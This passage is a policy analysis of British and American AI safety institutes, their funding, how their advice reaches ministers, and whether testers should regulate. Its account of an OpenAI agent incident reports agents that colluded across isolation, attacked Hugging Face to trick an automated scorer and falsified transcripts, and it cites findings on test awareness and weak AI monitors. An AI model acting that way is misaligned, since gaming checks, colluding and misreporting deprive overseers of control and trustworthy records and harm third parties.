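Jobs are insecure at both independent institutes and quasi-governmental bodies. FHI's researchers lost their posts when Oxford let their contracts lapse, and many of AISI's senior specialists have only 24-month contracts. METR competes on pay. Its best-paid staff earned around $250,000 in 2024, including pay from related organisations, well above the ordinary federal scale. METR's *Careers* now promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Barnes, who founded METR, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it needs people whom the labs would also like to employ because it has to assess increasingly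 complex arguments about safety.

Having many donors gives METR some protection if one leaves, but its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered only about eight months of spending at that year's rate. Epoch AI, one of AISI's contractors, depends more heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million gift in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. AISI also has a single funder, but that funder has promised it money until 2030.

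The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shows that losing a host institution can be as dangerous as losing a donor. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy institute, began inside FHI, became a separate non-profit in 2021, and kept operating after FHI closed.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI took public responsibility for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. METR then called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents of this kind, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. On 28 July, METR published a list of questions that outsiders should try to answer.

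It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to do the analysis (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Platformer pointed out that American law did not require OpenAI to give anyone access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes six days that two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent at OpenAI. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay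 them, but it provided about $400,000 worth of model usage to analyse the data.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, although related misconduct had begun in May and continued after 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled those METR had proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not look into whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked.

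Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers to a test, which had been the usual explanation. The test itself also drove agents to look for ways to cheat, because by its designers' estimate 30–40% of its targets were impossible to attack in the intended way. Although this explanation was convenient for OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues also reported the inconvenient finding that its agents had organised themselves on such a scale.

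The investigators disclosed several weaknesses in their evidence:

- They could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.
- Many transcripts had small gaps, and agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of them.
- There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They could not rule out that it had lied to them.
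- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the basic terms of the work. It took out some details of how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions without their noting it.
- OpenAI also commented on the draft, and they changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wrote that no other industry would call the investigation independent. The commenter praised the authors but wanted an outside body to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and has the legal power to demand evidence.

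The criticism is right about the terms but understates the result. Wijk and colleagues corrected the public account of the agents' motives and described the agents' instructions, which OpenAI's own report did not print. The public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account for questions outside their scope. Forlini reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but no outsider in this investigation could check whether that account was complete.

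AISI or CAISI would also have needed OpenAI's permission for this work. The non-profits had already published a plan for such an investigation and could start quickly without asking a minister, but they were small. Three people had six days on site to make sense of the activity of more than a thousand agents, some of which had run for days.

### Would an endowed institute do better?

Writing in a personal capacity in March 2026, Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that the usual institutions for research on AI governance all fail. Government bodies, he says, are politically fragile when they are new and hard to reform once they are established. University centres are vulnerable to decisions by their host universities, as FHI was. Bodies that companies pay for drift towards consensus. His example is the Partnership on AI, which he calls "a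 very well-funded conversation" and which technology companies founded and largely fund.

His evidence is uneven. He writes that the American institute was "dismantled", but CAISI went on testing models, and AISI has been promised much more money since he wrote. Political control is a better objection to government bodies than the risk of early closure. One closure at Oxford is also weak evidence about universities in general, since many have run research centres for decades.

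Wallsten proposes a free-standing institute with about 14 resident scholars, a budget of roughly $12 million a year and its own board, located away from any political capital. Two or three AI companies and one or two foundations would start it, and a permanent endowment of $250 million would follow. Donors could not take the money back, sit on the board or veto its decisions. The scholars would study how companies and countries compete over AI, whether safety policies change what companies do, and which international agreements anyone could verify. If their work had not informed any decision after five years, Wallsten would redesign the institute or close it.

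The companies could easily afford the whole endowment, which would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's value in May 2026. Motivating them to pay would be harder. Wallsten argues that all of them would gain from credible outside research, because a preventable disaster could bring excessive regulation or destroy public trust. But each company would gain whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay. They would also give up all control over an institute that might recommend rules they dislike.

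Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Meta's platforms, is a partial precedent. Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but in two instalments, the second because the board was spending the first. A true endowment has to cover its spending from its returns. Spending $12 million a year from $250 million means drawing 4.8%, so to keep up with inflation as well, the investments would need to earn perhaps 7% or 8% a year. That is possible, but it leaves little margin for a decade of poor returns.

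If a company gave shares and the institute kept them, the institute's income would depend on the success of a business it was supposed to study. A cash gift would avoid this. Wallsten acknowledges that founders would still have a lasting influence through the first trustees and the first director. Foundations could pay instead, although $250 million is about 11 times the gift that Epoch AI received in October.

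Wallsten says his institute would not need access, because its questions would be about incentives and institutions. He compares it to the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation whose scholars developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence after Los Alamos had built the bomb.

The comparison only partly supports Wallsten. RAND, his main example of creative independence, was a private body, and its scholars did not need uranium. But they did have classified information, and the US Air Force paid for most of their early work.

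He also wants the institute to analyse incidents and establish "shared facts" about them. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that this would be hard without access. Wijk and colleagues did not need the main model's weights or training data, but they could not have established the agents' motives without transcripts that only OpenAI could provide. An endowed institute would also have to ask for such records. It could refuse bad terms, since it would not need the company's money or its next model, but it could then analyse only what the company chose to publish.

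So the proposal suits research on treaties, competition and company promises much better than it suits testing. It would also cost $12 million a year, more than METR spent in 2024, and a donor could reasonably prefer to give METR the money.

### Independent researchers on government money

Many researchers outside government work partly for it. METR lists AISI among its funders and partners. It also has a contract to help the EU AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control, and says the contract provides a small part of its income. AISI's grant programmes support dozens of other projects.

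What researchers give up depends on whether they work under a grant or a contract. With a grant, they usually propose the project and publish the results, but they must fit the funder's priorities and reapply when the money runs out. British government grants also generally bar recipients from spending the money on lobbying, which matters more to a policy institute than to a laboratory. Under a contract, the government chooses the research question and may control whether the results are published.

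Government money can also affect an institute's other relationships. METR advises a regulator that can fine the companies that share confidential information with METR. METR's confidentiality rules should keep its work for the regulator separate from its work with companies, but a nervous company might still share less. An institute that hopes for another grant from AISI also has a reason to soften its criticism of AISI.

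Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI not to become a research funder, because it should save its technical staff for work that only it can do. However, grants let AISI support research in subjects where it has no specialists, and the researchers can keep their university posts. But the field is small, so if AISI funded much of it, few qualified people would be left to point out AISI's mistakes.

Taking companies' money can also prevent an institute from getting government work. METR's refusal of company fees should help it under the European Commission's conflict-of-interest rules for outside testers, while an evaluator that charges developers, as Apollo Research does, may have to do more to show that it has no conflict of interest.

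## How does their advice reach ministers and legislators?

Most of AISI's advice goes first to ministers, who decide how much of it Parliament and the public can see. CAISI is in a similar position. Since the Trump administration stopped CAISI's public reports in June 2026, its findings on American models have reached decision-makers mainly in private.

### Seven channels

| Channel | Who sees the advice | Who can stop it |
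|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Ministers, cleared officials and sometimes the developer | Senior officials, before it reaches a minister |
| An AISI leader who also advises the prime minister | The prime minister and close aides | The prime minister, by ending the appointment |
| Published report | Anyone | Ministers, and perhaps the developer |
| Open letter | Anyone | Ministers |
| Evidence to a committee | MPs and usually the public | Ministers, who direct the officials giving evidence |
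| International AI Safety Report | Anyone | Its chair and authors, who control the text |
| Staff who move to policy posts | Their new colleagues | Whoever makes the appointment |

AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, The Star reported. In a private briefing, it can explain exactly how an attack works, which would be dangerous to publish. But nobody outside government will know if a minister ignores the briefing.

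Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She could take a worrying result directly to the prime minister without going through a ministry. But a prime minister's adviser helps to make policy, and so may find it harder to tell him that the policy is wrong. Her current part-time post as security adviser to the AI Taskforce provides a weaker link of the same kind.

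Published reports can reach legislators without a minister's help. The House of Lords Library, which writes briefings for peers, quoted AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* on models' growing ability to evade human control. It also quoted the International AI Safety Report, a research survey written by experts from many countries, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. AISI provides the survey's secretariat, which organises the work but does not decide the conclusions, so a British minister would have trouble removing a passage they disliked.

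Staff who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Oliver Ilott, who used to run AISI, now leads the AI Taskforce, where he can correct a colleague who misreads a test result. Henry de Zoete advised Rishi Sunak on AI before becoming an AISI director.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. They wrote that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

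The German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) lists much of the evidence in the letter:

- OpenAI said its average researcher now directed almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day the researcher worked. At the start of the year the figure was half a day.
- Anthropic said AI led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
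- About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their activity, and people looked at about 50 of them.
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test in 85% of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this.
- When GPT-6.2 Astra had to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known rule violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

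The last result is bad news for anyone hoping to supervise AI with AI, because the monitor performed worse when given more evidence. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence because AISI depends on the companies for them, and each company may count "AI-led" work differently.

The directors also said AI was getting better at hacking. The length of cyber tasks it could complete alone had once doubled every eight months, but by February it was doubling in under five, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The strongest models since then had improved even faster.

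De Zoete and Burnikell were "highly uncertain" but concluded that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Neither The Straits Times nor ai-monitor mentions a request for a new law or for the AI Security Institute (AISI) to have its own powers. The closest thing to a list of recommendations was the *Technical primer*, a public explainer that AISI released with the letter. It covers what developers could do about the automation of AI research and what evidence would help governments track it. It also notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

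Burnham responded the day after the letter's date. He read its conclusion aloud to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees and questions the prime minister on policy. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plans:

- a new cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair;
- a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 countries will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027;
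- new international standards, on which AISI will publish details before the G20's next meeting, in Miami;
- an offer to share AISI's expertise with other governments.

The compact would rest on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for the public good. In *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, sent to the MPs that evening, Burnham (2026) conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027 before acting.

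The response left AISI's access to models voluntary. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. His office mentioned £500 million for testing and cyber defence, which was already in the Budget.

It is hard to isolate the letter's effect. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors dated it, and his office said his views came from those calls as well as from talking to AISI. A cyberattack, which he said AI had probably assisted, had also forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week. The attack was still shaping the debate on 2 December, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of more, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

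### Can officials warn the public?

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter. It appeared on the government's website about ten minutes after the press release announcing his response, so the release was planned.

British civil servants must serve the government of the day and keep their advice to ministers confidential unless permitted to disclose it. In practice, AISI's directors can issue a public warning when it suits the prime minister. This warning supported a campaign he wanted to lead. If they had written that his own policy was inadequate, he could have kept the letter private, and outsiders cannot know whether AISI has sent such letters.

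Publishing the letter was still useful. It contained specific figures that were awkward for two powerful companies, and it kept the directors' doubts, which Burnham also read out. His own phrase, "a dangerous tipping point", was less cautious, and his critics can quote it if he does little about a danger he has publicly accepted.

Officials at a legally independent body have more freedom to publish their advice. Two deputy governors of the Bank of England, Breeden and Woods, gave the chancellor and other ministers their views on AI in finance in a letter, *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*. The Bank published the letter itself and did not need a minister to release it.

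### The committee that could not get a meeting

In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee was completing an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records that it questioned Narayan and two other ministers on 8 July. The committee also asked that month to meet AISI, but received no confirmation until early September. AISI then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away.

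Byrne, the committee's chair, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). He said the meeting was central to the inquiry, asked for a reply within eight days and copied in Narayan.

On the same day, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, drew on AISI's hacking tests and mentioned the incident in which AISI's test agents had misbehaved. MPs could read this minister's account of AISI's work while a committee was still trying to arrange a meeting with the people who had done it.

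Under UK Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly rules, civil servants who appear before a parliamentary committee speak for their ministers and under their direction. They should explain government policy without giving personal opinions, and they normally do not reveal what they advised. Parliament has never formally accepted these rules, and committees can summon witnesses, but they rarely force a dispute over an official. American officials face a similar constraint, because the White House budget office usually clears an agency's written testimony before Congress receives it.

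AISI answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed the institute in 2025, promised to keep both Houses informed of its work. Likewise, the chair of the Commons science committee sent her questions about the Hugging Face break-in to a minister, in a letter published on the UK Parliament website. By contrast, the head of the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, is an officer of the House of Commons and reports to MPs, and ministers cannot stop the reports.

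There is no public evidence that a minister blocked the business committee's meeting. AISI was changing ministries that summer and dealing with the consequences of its hacking tests, so disorganisation could explain the delay. But AISI had no legal duty to Parliament that would have made it prioritise the request.

AISI appeared before the committee on 13 October, on the last panel, alongside senior government officials. The committee had first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns. It had then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they worked with AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports Byrne's complaint the next day that, by senior officials' own account, the government had yet to decide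 what to do or when.

The shared panel made it easy for MPs to ask about policy, but it blurred the difference between AISI's technical judgement and the government's position. The session was the first in a long-term inquiry into how AI is adopted, governed and kept safe. Five weeks later, in *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed AISI's lack of a legal right to see models as one of the gaps in Britain's defences.

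### Has the advice changed a decision?

The best-documented case is AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. On 15 April, two ministers told business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They told companies to plan for rapid improvement in AI over the next year.

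The evaluation clearly influenced the ministers' warning, since they named it and acted within days of it. It probably had less effect on their advice to businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for official alerts. The ministers acknowledged that the same measures protect against ordinary attacks. They also had other reasons to write. OpenAI had just expanded its own programme for giving cybersecurity specialists access to its models, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published a similar warning in the Financial Times at about the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

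The finding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also became less precise when Kendall and Jarvis repeated it. They wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. AISI's published trend is based on the length of the hacking tasks that a model can finish alone, in what the institute calls a "narrow cyber suite". Narayan was more careful in September, when he told Parliament that the length of these tasks had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were well ahead of the trend.

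Other claims of influence are less well supported. Later in April, Kendall said that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" to learn from AISI, and linked this interest to the Mythos test (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). As the minister responsible for AISI, she had every reason to praise it. AISI did sign an agreement with Australia's institute in May, but Leung had visited Australia's leaders the year before, so the agreement may have had little to do with the Mythos test. Narayan's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from April, described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions, but did not identify a decision that changed.

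No public document shows a minister changing plans after hearing from AISI, which would be the most convincing proof of its influence, though such advice would normally be confidential. In one clear case, ministers have not acted on the views of AISI's leaders, who called a statutory footing critical in 2024 and still do not have one.

### How established science advice differs

Britain's government chief scientific adviser is also a civil servant who advises ministers largely in private. In an emergency, however, the adviser brings together the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which includes many outside experts. The government began regularly publishing SAGE's minutes in May 2020, after criticism of its secrecy during the pandemic. That September, SAGE listed a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown among the measures ministers should consider at once. Ministers chose milder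 restrictions, and the public learned what SAGE had advised three weeks later, when the government published the minutes. AISI does not routinely publish its advice, even after a delay.

Outside scientists who advise the government have more protection than its own staff. In 2009 the home secretary dismissed David Nutt, a professor who chaired the official advisory council on drugs, for publicly criticising drugs policy. Many scientists protested, and in 2010 the government adopted principles that leave independent advisers free to discuss their research in public. Ministers are also supposed to explain decisions that go against scientific advice. But the principles do not apply to civil servants, including AISI's staff.

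The US National Academies, private bodies that Congress and federal agencies often ask for scientific advice, have more assurance that their advice will be published. Federal law generally requires them to publish the final reports they write for agencies, except for material such as classified information. The agency that pays for a report cannot rewrite its conclusions, but usually has no duty to reply to them.

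The Climate Change Committee, an independent statutory body, reports to Parliament every year on the government's progress in cutting emissions, and British law requires ministers to respond by 15 October. Commons committees rely on a convention that the government responds within two months, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) states on its first page. Ministers should therefore answer the business committee's report on AI safety by mid-January 2027. Burnham answered AISI's letter within a day, though he was not required to reply.

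## Should the body that tests AI models also regulate them?

The power to access a model and the power to stop its release are separate. A law could give both to one body, split them between two bodies, or grant neither. AISI and CAISI have neither power. People cite two American precedents for separating testers from regulators, but these better support separating a safety body from officials who promote its industry.

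### Four designs

| Design | Who tests? | Who decides whether a model is safe enough? | Who can stop a release? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body without powers, as in Britain and the US | A state-backed institute, if the company agrees | The company | The company, unless ministers can use some other law | Taxpayers |
| Combined body, such as the EU AI Office | The regulator, or experts it appoints | The regulator | The regulator | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy |
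| Testing body with a separate regulator | A state-backed institute | The regulator | The regulator | Taxpayers for the tests, and taxpayers or a levy for the regulator |
| Licensed private verifiers, as in California's SB 813 proposal | Private organisations | The verifier, by standards the state has approved | The company, though it may lose its certificate | Companies, through fees |

A testing body without regulatory powers is quick to set up, and companies have little to fear from it. But it can't overrule a company. If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees, the developer can release it anyway.

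When one body both tests and regulates AI models, the people who ran the tests can explain them directly to the people who make regulatory decisions. But the body also has a stake in its past decisions. If it cleared a model that later caused a disaster, its staff would be tempted to defend the original test.

A separate regulator can question the tester's work, and the tester can report that a result is ambiguous without having to turn it into a legal decision. South Korea divides the work in roughly this way. But both bodies need people who understand frontier models, and there are too few to staff even one. A regulator without such people would have to accept whatever the tester or the company told it.

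### The ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ".

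The other nine are:

- no definition of unacceptable harms or of how much risk is too much;
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release;
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
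- inadequate rules on liability and compensation;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

Giving AISI a right of access would fill only one of the ten gaps. Filling several of the others would require someone to set limits, receive reports and order a halt, which is a regulator's work. The committee said that "AISI is not a regulator", and it reportedly wants any new regulator to be separate from AISI. It also said that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable, rather than leave those decisions to technical experts alone.

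The MPs thought Britain might need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. They asked the government for a strategy explaining how new and existing laws would fit together.

British employers already have a general duty to protect people from harm, under a 1974 law on health and safety at work. The Health and Safety Executive enforces that law and can order dangerous work to stop. The Executive also has its own laboratory, in Buxton, so Britain has long experience of a body that both tests and enforces.

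Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called in September for a new oversight body that would regulate the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). That is a much bigger job than overseeing a few frontier developers, and AISI's specialists in hacking and biology would be an odd choice for much of it.

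### From a promise of binding rules to the case against them

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the new government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, but no bill followed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

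The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that a British AI law could leave the country without access to frontier models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He opposed making testing before release a legal duty and said no country could pass such a law alone. He argued that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

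Officials fear that creating a regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin relays. If they are right, separating AISI from the regulator would not solve the problem, because companies might withdraw that access over a law that another body enforced.

Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), provides some evidence on Reynolds's argument. Compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU's extra four percentage points are a rough guide to how many releases its stricter rules have delayed or prevented, and they fall well short of a general loss of access. But the EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose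 models until August 2026, and it is a much larger market than Britain. The figures also cover only public releases, so they are weak evidence of whether companies would still show AISI their models early.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is true, but it would not help with a model that is not offered in Britain. Voluntary access is not secure either. AISI lost some of it for 17 days in the autumn, even though there was no British law to provoke the companies.

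The government has itself sought new powers, tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would go much further, letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model.

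As Smith reads it, the government was asking for something close to the compulsory testing that Reynolds rejected seven weeks later. The two positions are easier to reconcile if ministers want the power only to protect essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) supports this, since it focuses on hospitals, utilities and the reporting of near misses. But it also quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". On the same day, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. Ministers therefore accept the case for independent testing but disagree with the committee about whether it should be compulsory.

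### Proposals for compulsory testing

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that AISI and existing regulators should have legal powers to demand access to models, training data and documentation, and to block the release of unsafe products. It compared AI with medicines, whose makers must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. It also warned that testing a model on its own reveals only part of the danger, since much depends on how a hospital or an employer uses it. That is an argument for involving the regulators that already oversee hospitals and employers, rather than giving all the powers to AISI.

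ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, wants to make AISI a regulator. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, called for requiring companies to get a licence before training the most powerful models. Using AISI would save the years it might take to recruit a second team. This is a strong argument for someone who thinks disaster could be close. But AISI's staff joined to do research, and some might leave if much of their work became licensing decisions and court cases.

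In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to the Energy Department for testing. Developers could not release these systems without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would not make release depend on a good result, which shows that a government could require access without giving the tester a veto.

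Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in some respects in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government authority to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Evaluators inside an AI company could help prevent accidents while the company is using a model only internally, before outside testers would normally see it. American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since the late 1970s. An inspector can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, to avoid growing too close to its staff.

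David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Large companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A threshold that exempted all but the few leading developers would largely address this concern. It would be harder to keep evaluators independent of a company whose offices they worked in every day.

### Licensed private verifiers

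California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would give much of the work to private organisations. As first drafted, it let the state's attorney general license bodies that would set safety standards and certify AI developers that met them. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would get some protection from lawsuits if its model injured someone or damaged property. The licensed bodies could charge developers for their work, and the attorney general could charge the bodies for their licences.

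The idea draws heavily on a 2019 paper by Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They argued that governments were too slow and had too little expertise to write detailed rules for AI. A government could instead state the outcomes it wanted and let licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve them.

Private verifiers could pay higher salaries than AISI or CAISI and would not depend on annual budgets. But developers would choose and pay their own verifier, a weakness credit-rating agencies share. Under SB 813, the attorney general could withdraw a verifier's licence if it lost its independence or if its methods became obsolete. To use that power well, the state would still need its own experts who understand the tests.

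Medical device certification in Europe shows how a company can deceive its verifier. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the quality system of the French breast-implant maker PIP for more than a decade. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors, who usually announced their visits. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and by then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. An AI developer could similarly deceive a verifier by showing it a different version of the model from the one customers would use. A verifier needs the right to make surprise checks and an incentive to use that right even when the developer is paying it.

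SB 813 would also leave no one able to stop a release, because a developer that failed to get a certificate could still launch its model and accept a greater risk of being sued. The Great American AI Act, the draft bill under which CAISI would license auditors, is stricter because frontier developers could not opt out. Britain may adopt a milder version. The Cabinet Office has promised to support AI verification, meaning checks on what companies claim about how they developed and tested their systems, but has not yet said what form that support will take.

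### The accident investigator

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began work in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of aircraft and airlines. The board often had to ask whether the FAA had contributed to a crash, which meant investigating its own parent department. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975 under a 1974 act, which stated that no agency could do this work properly unless it was totally separate from every other agency.

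One case from those years shows why an investigator needs to be able to criticise a regulator, and why criticism may not be enough. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Canada. The crew landed safely, and the board recommended changes to the door. The FAA let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, handle the problem through voluntary notices to airlines instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

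The NTSB cannot order anyone to change an aircraft, but it can legally take control of wreckage and demand documents and testimony, and the transport secretary must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. AISI has no such powers. The NTSB is therefore a good precedent for an investigator that is separate from the regulator but has a legal right to evidence.

The NTSB is also a better template for investigating AI incidents than for testing models before release. It normally starts work after something has gone wrong. Before an aircraft can carry passengers, the same agency, the FAA, oversees its testing and decides whether to certify it. A board like the NTSB could have demanded OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack, which METR and Redwood had to negotiate for, but it would not have seen the model beforehand.

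The analogy is even weaker internationally. Under an aviation treaty, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the plane takes part. No treaty gives Britain a comparable right to lead an investigation when an American model causes harm there.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had the conflicting jobs of promoting civilian nuclear power and deciding whether reactors were safe. By the early 1970s critics thought it was putting promotion ahead of safety. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's experts said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown, and complained that their superiors had played down such doubts.

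In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Safety was one motive, but after the 1973 oil crisis the White House also wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy.

The split separated promotion from regulation, and Congress gave the new regulator its own research office so that it would not have to rely on the promoters' findings. People sometimes cite the split as a reason to separate testing from regulation, but the precedent suggests that a regulator of AI should have its own testers.

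The more useful lesson for AISI and CAISI is about their place in government, since both sit alongside officials who promote the AI industry. Giving either body legal powers without moving it would recreate something like the old commission, with the same political leaders responsible for both the industry's success and its safety.

AI models differ from reactors in important ways. The US government had developed nuclear technology itself and initially knew more about it than the electricity companies did, whereas AI companies know more about frontier models than any government does. A reactor also stays in one place and runs for decades, which leaves time for a review lasting years. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and people can use it from another country.

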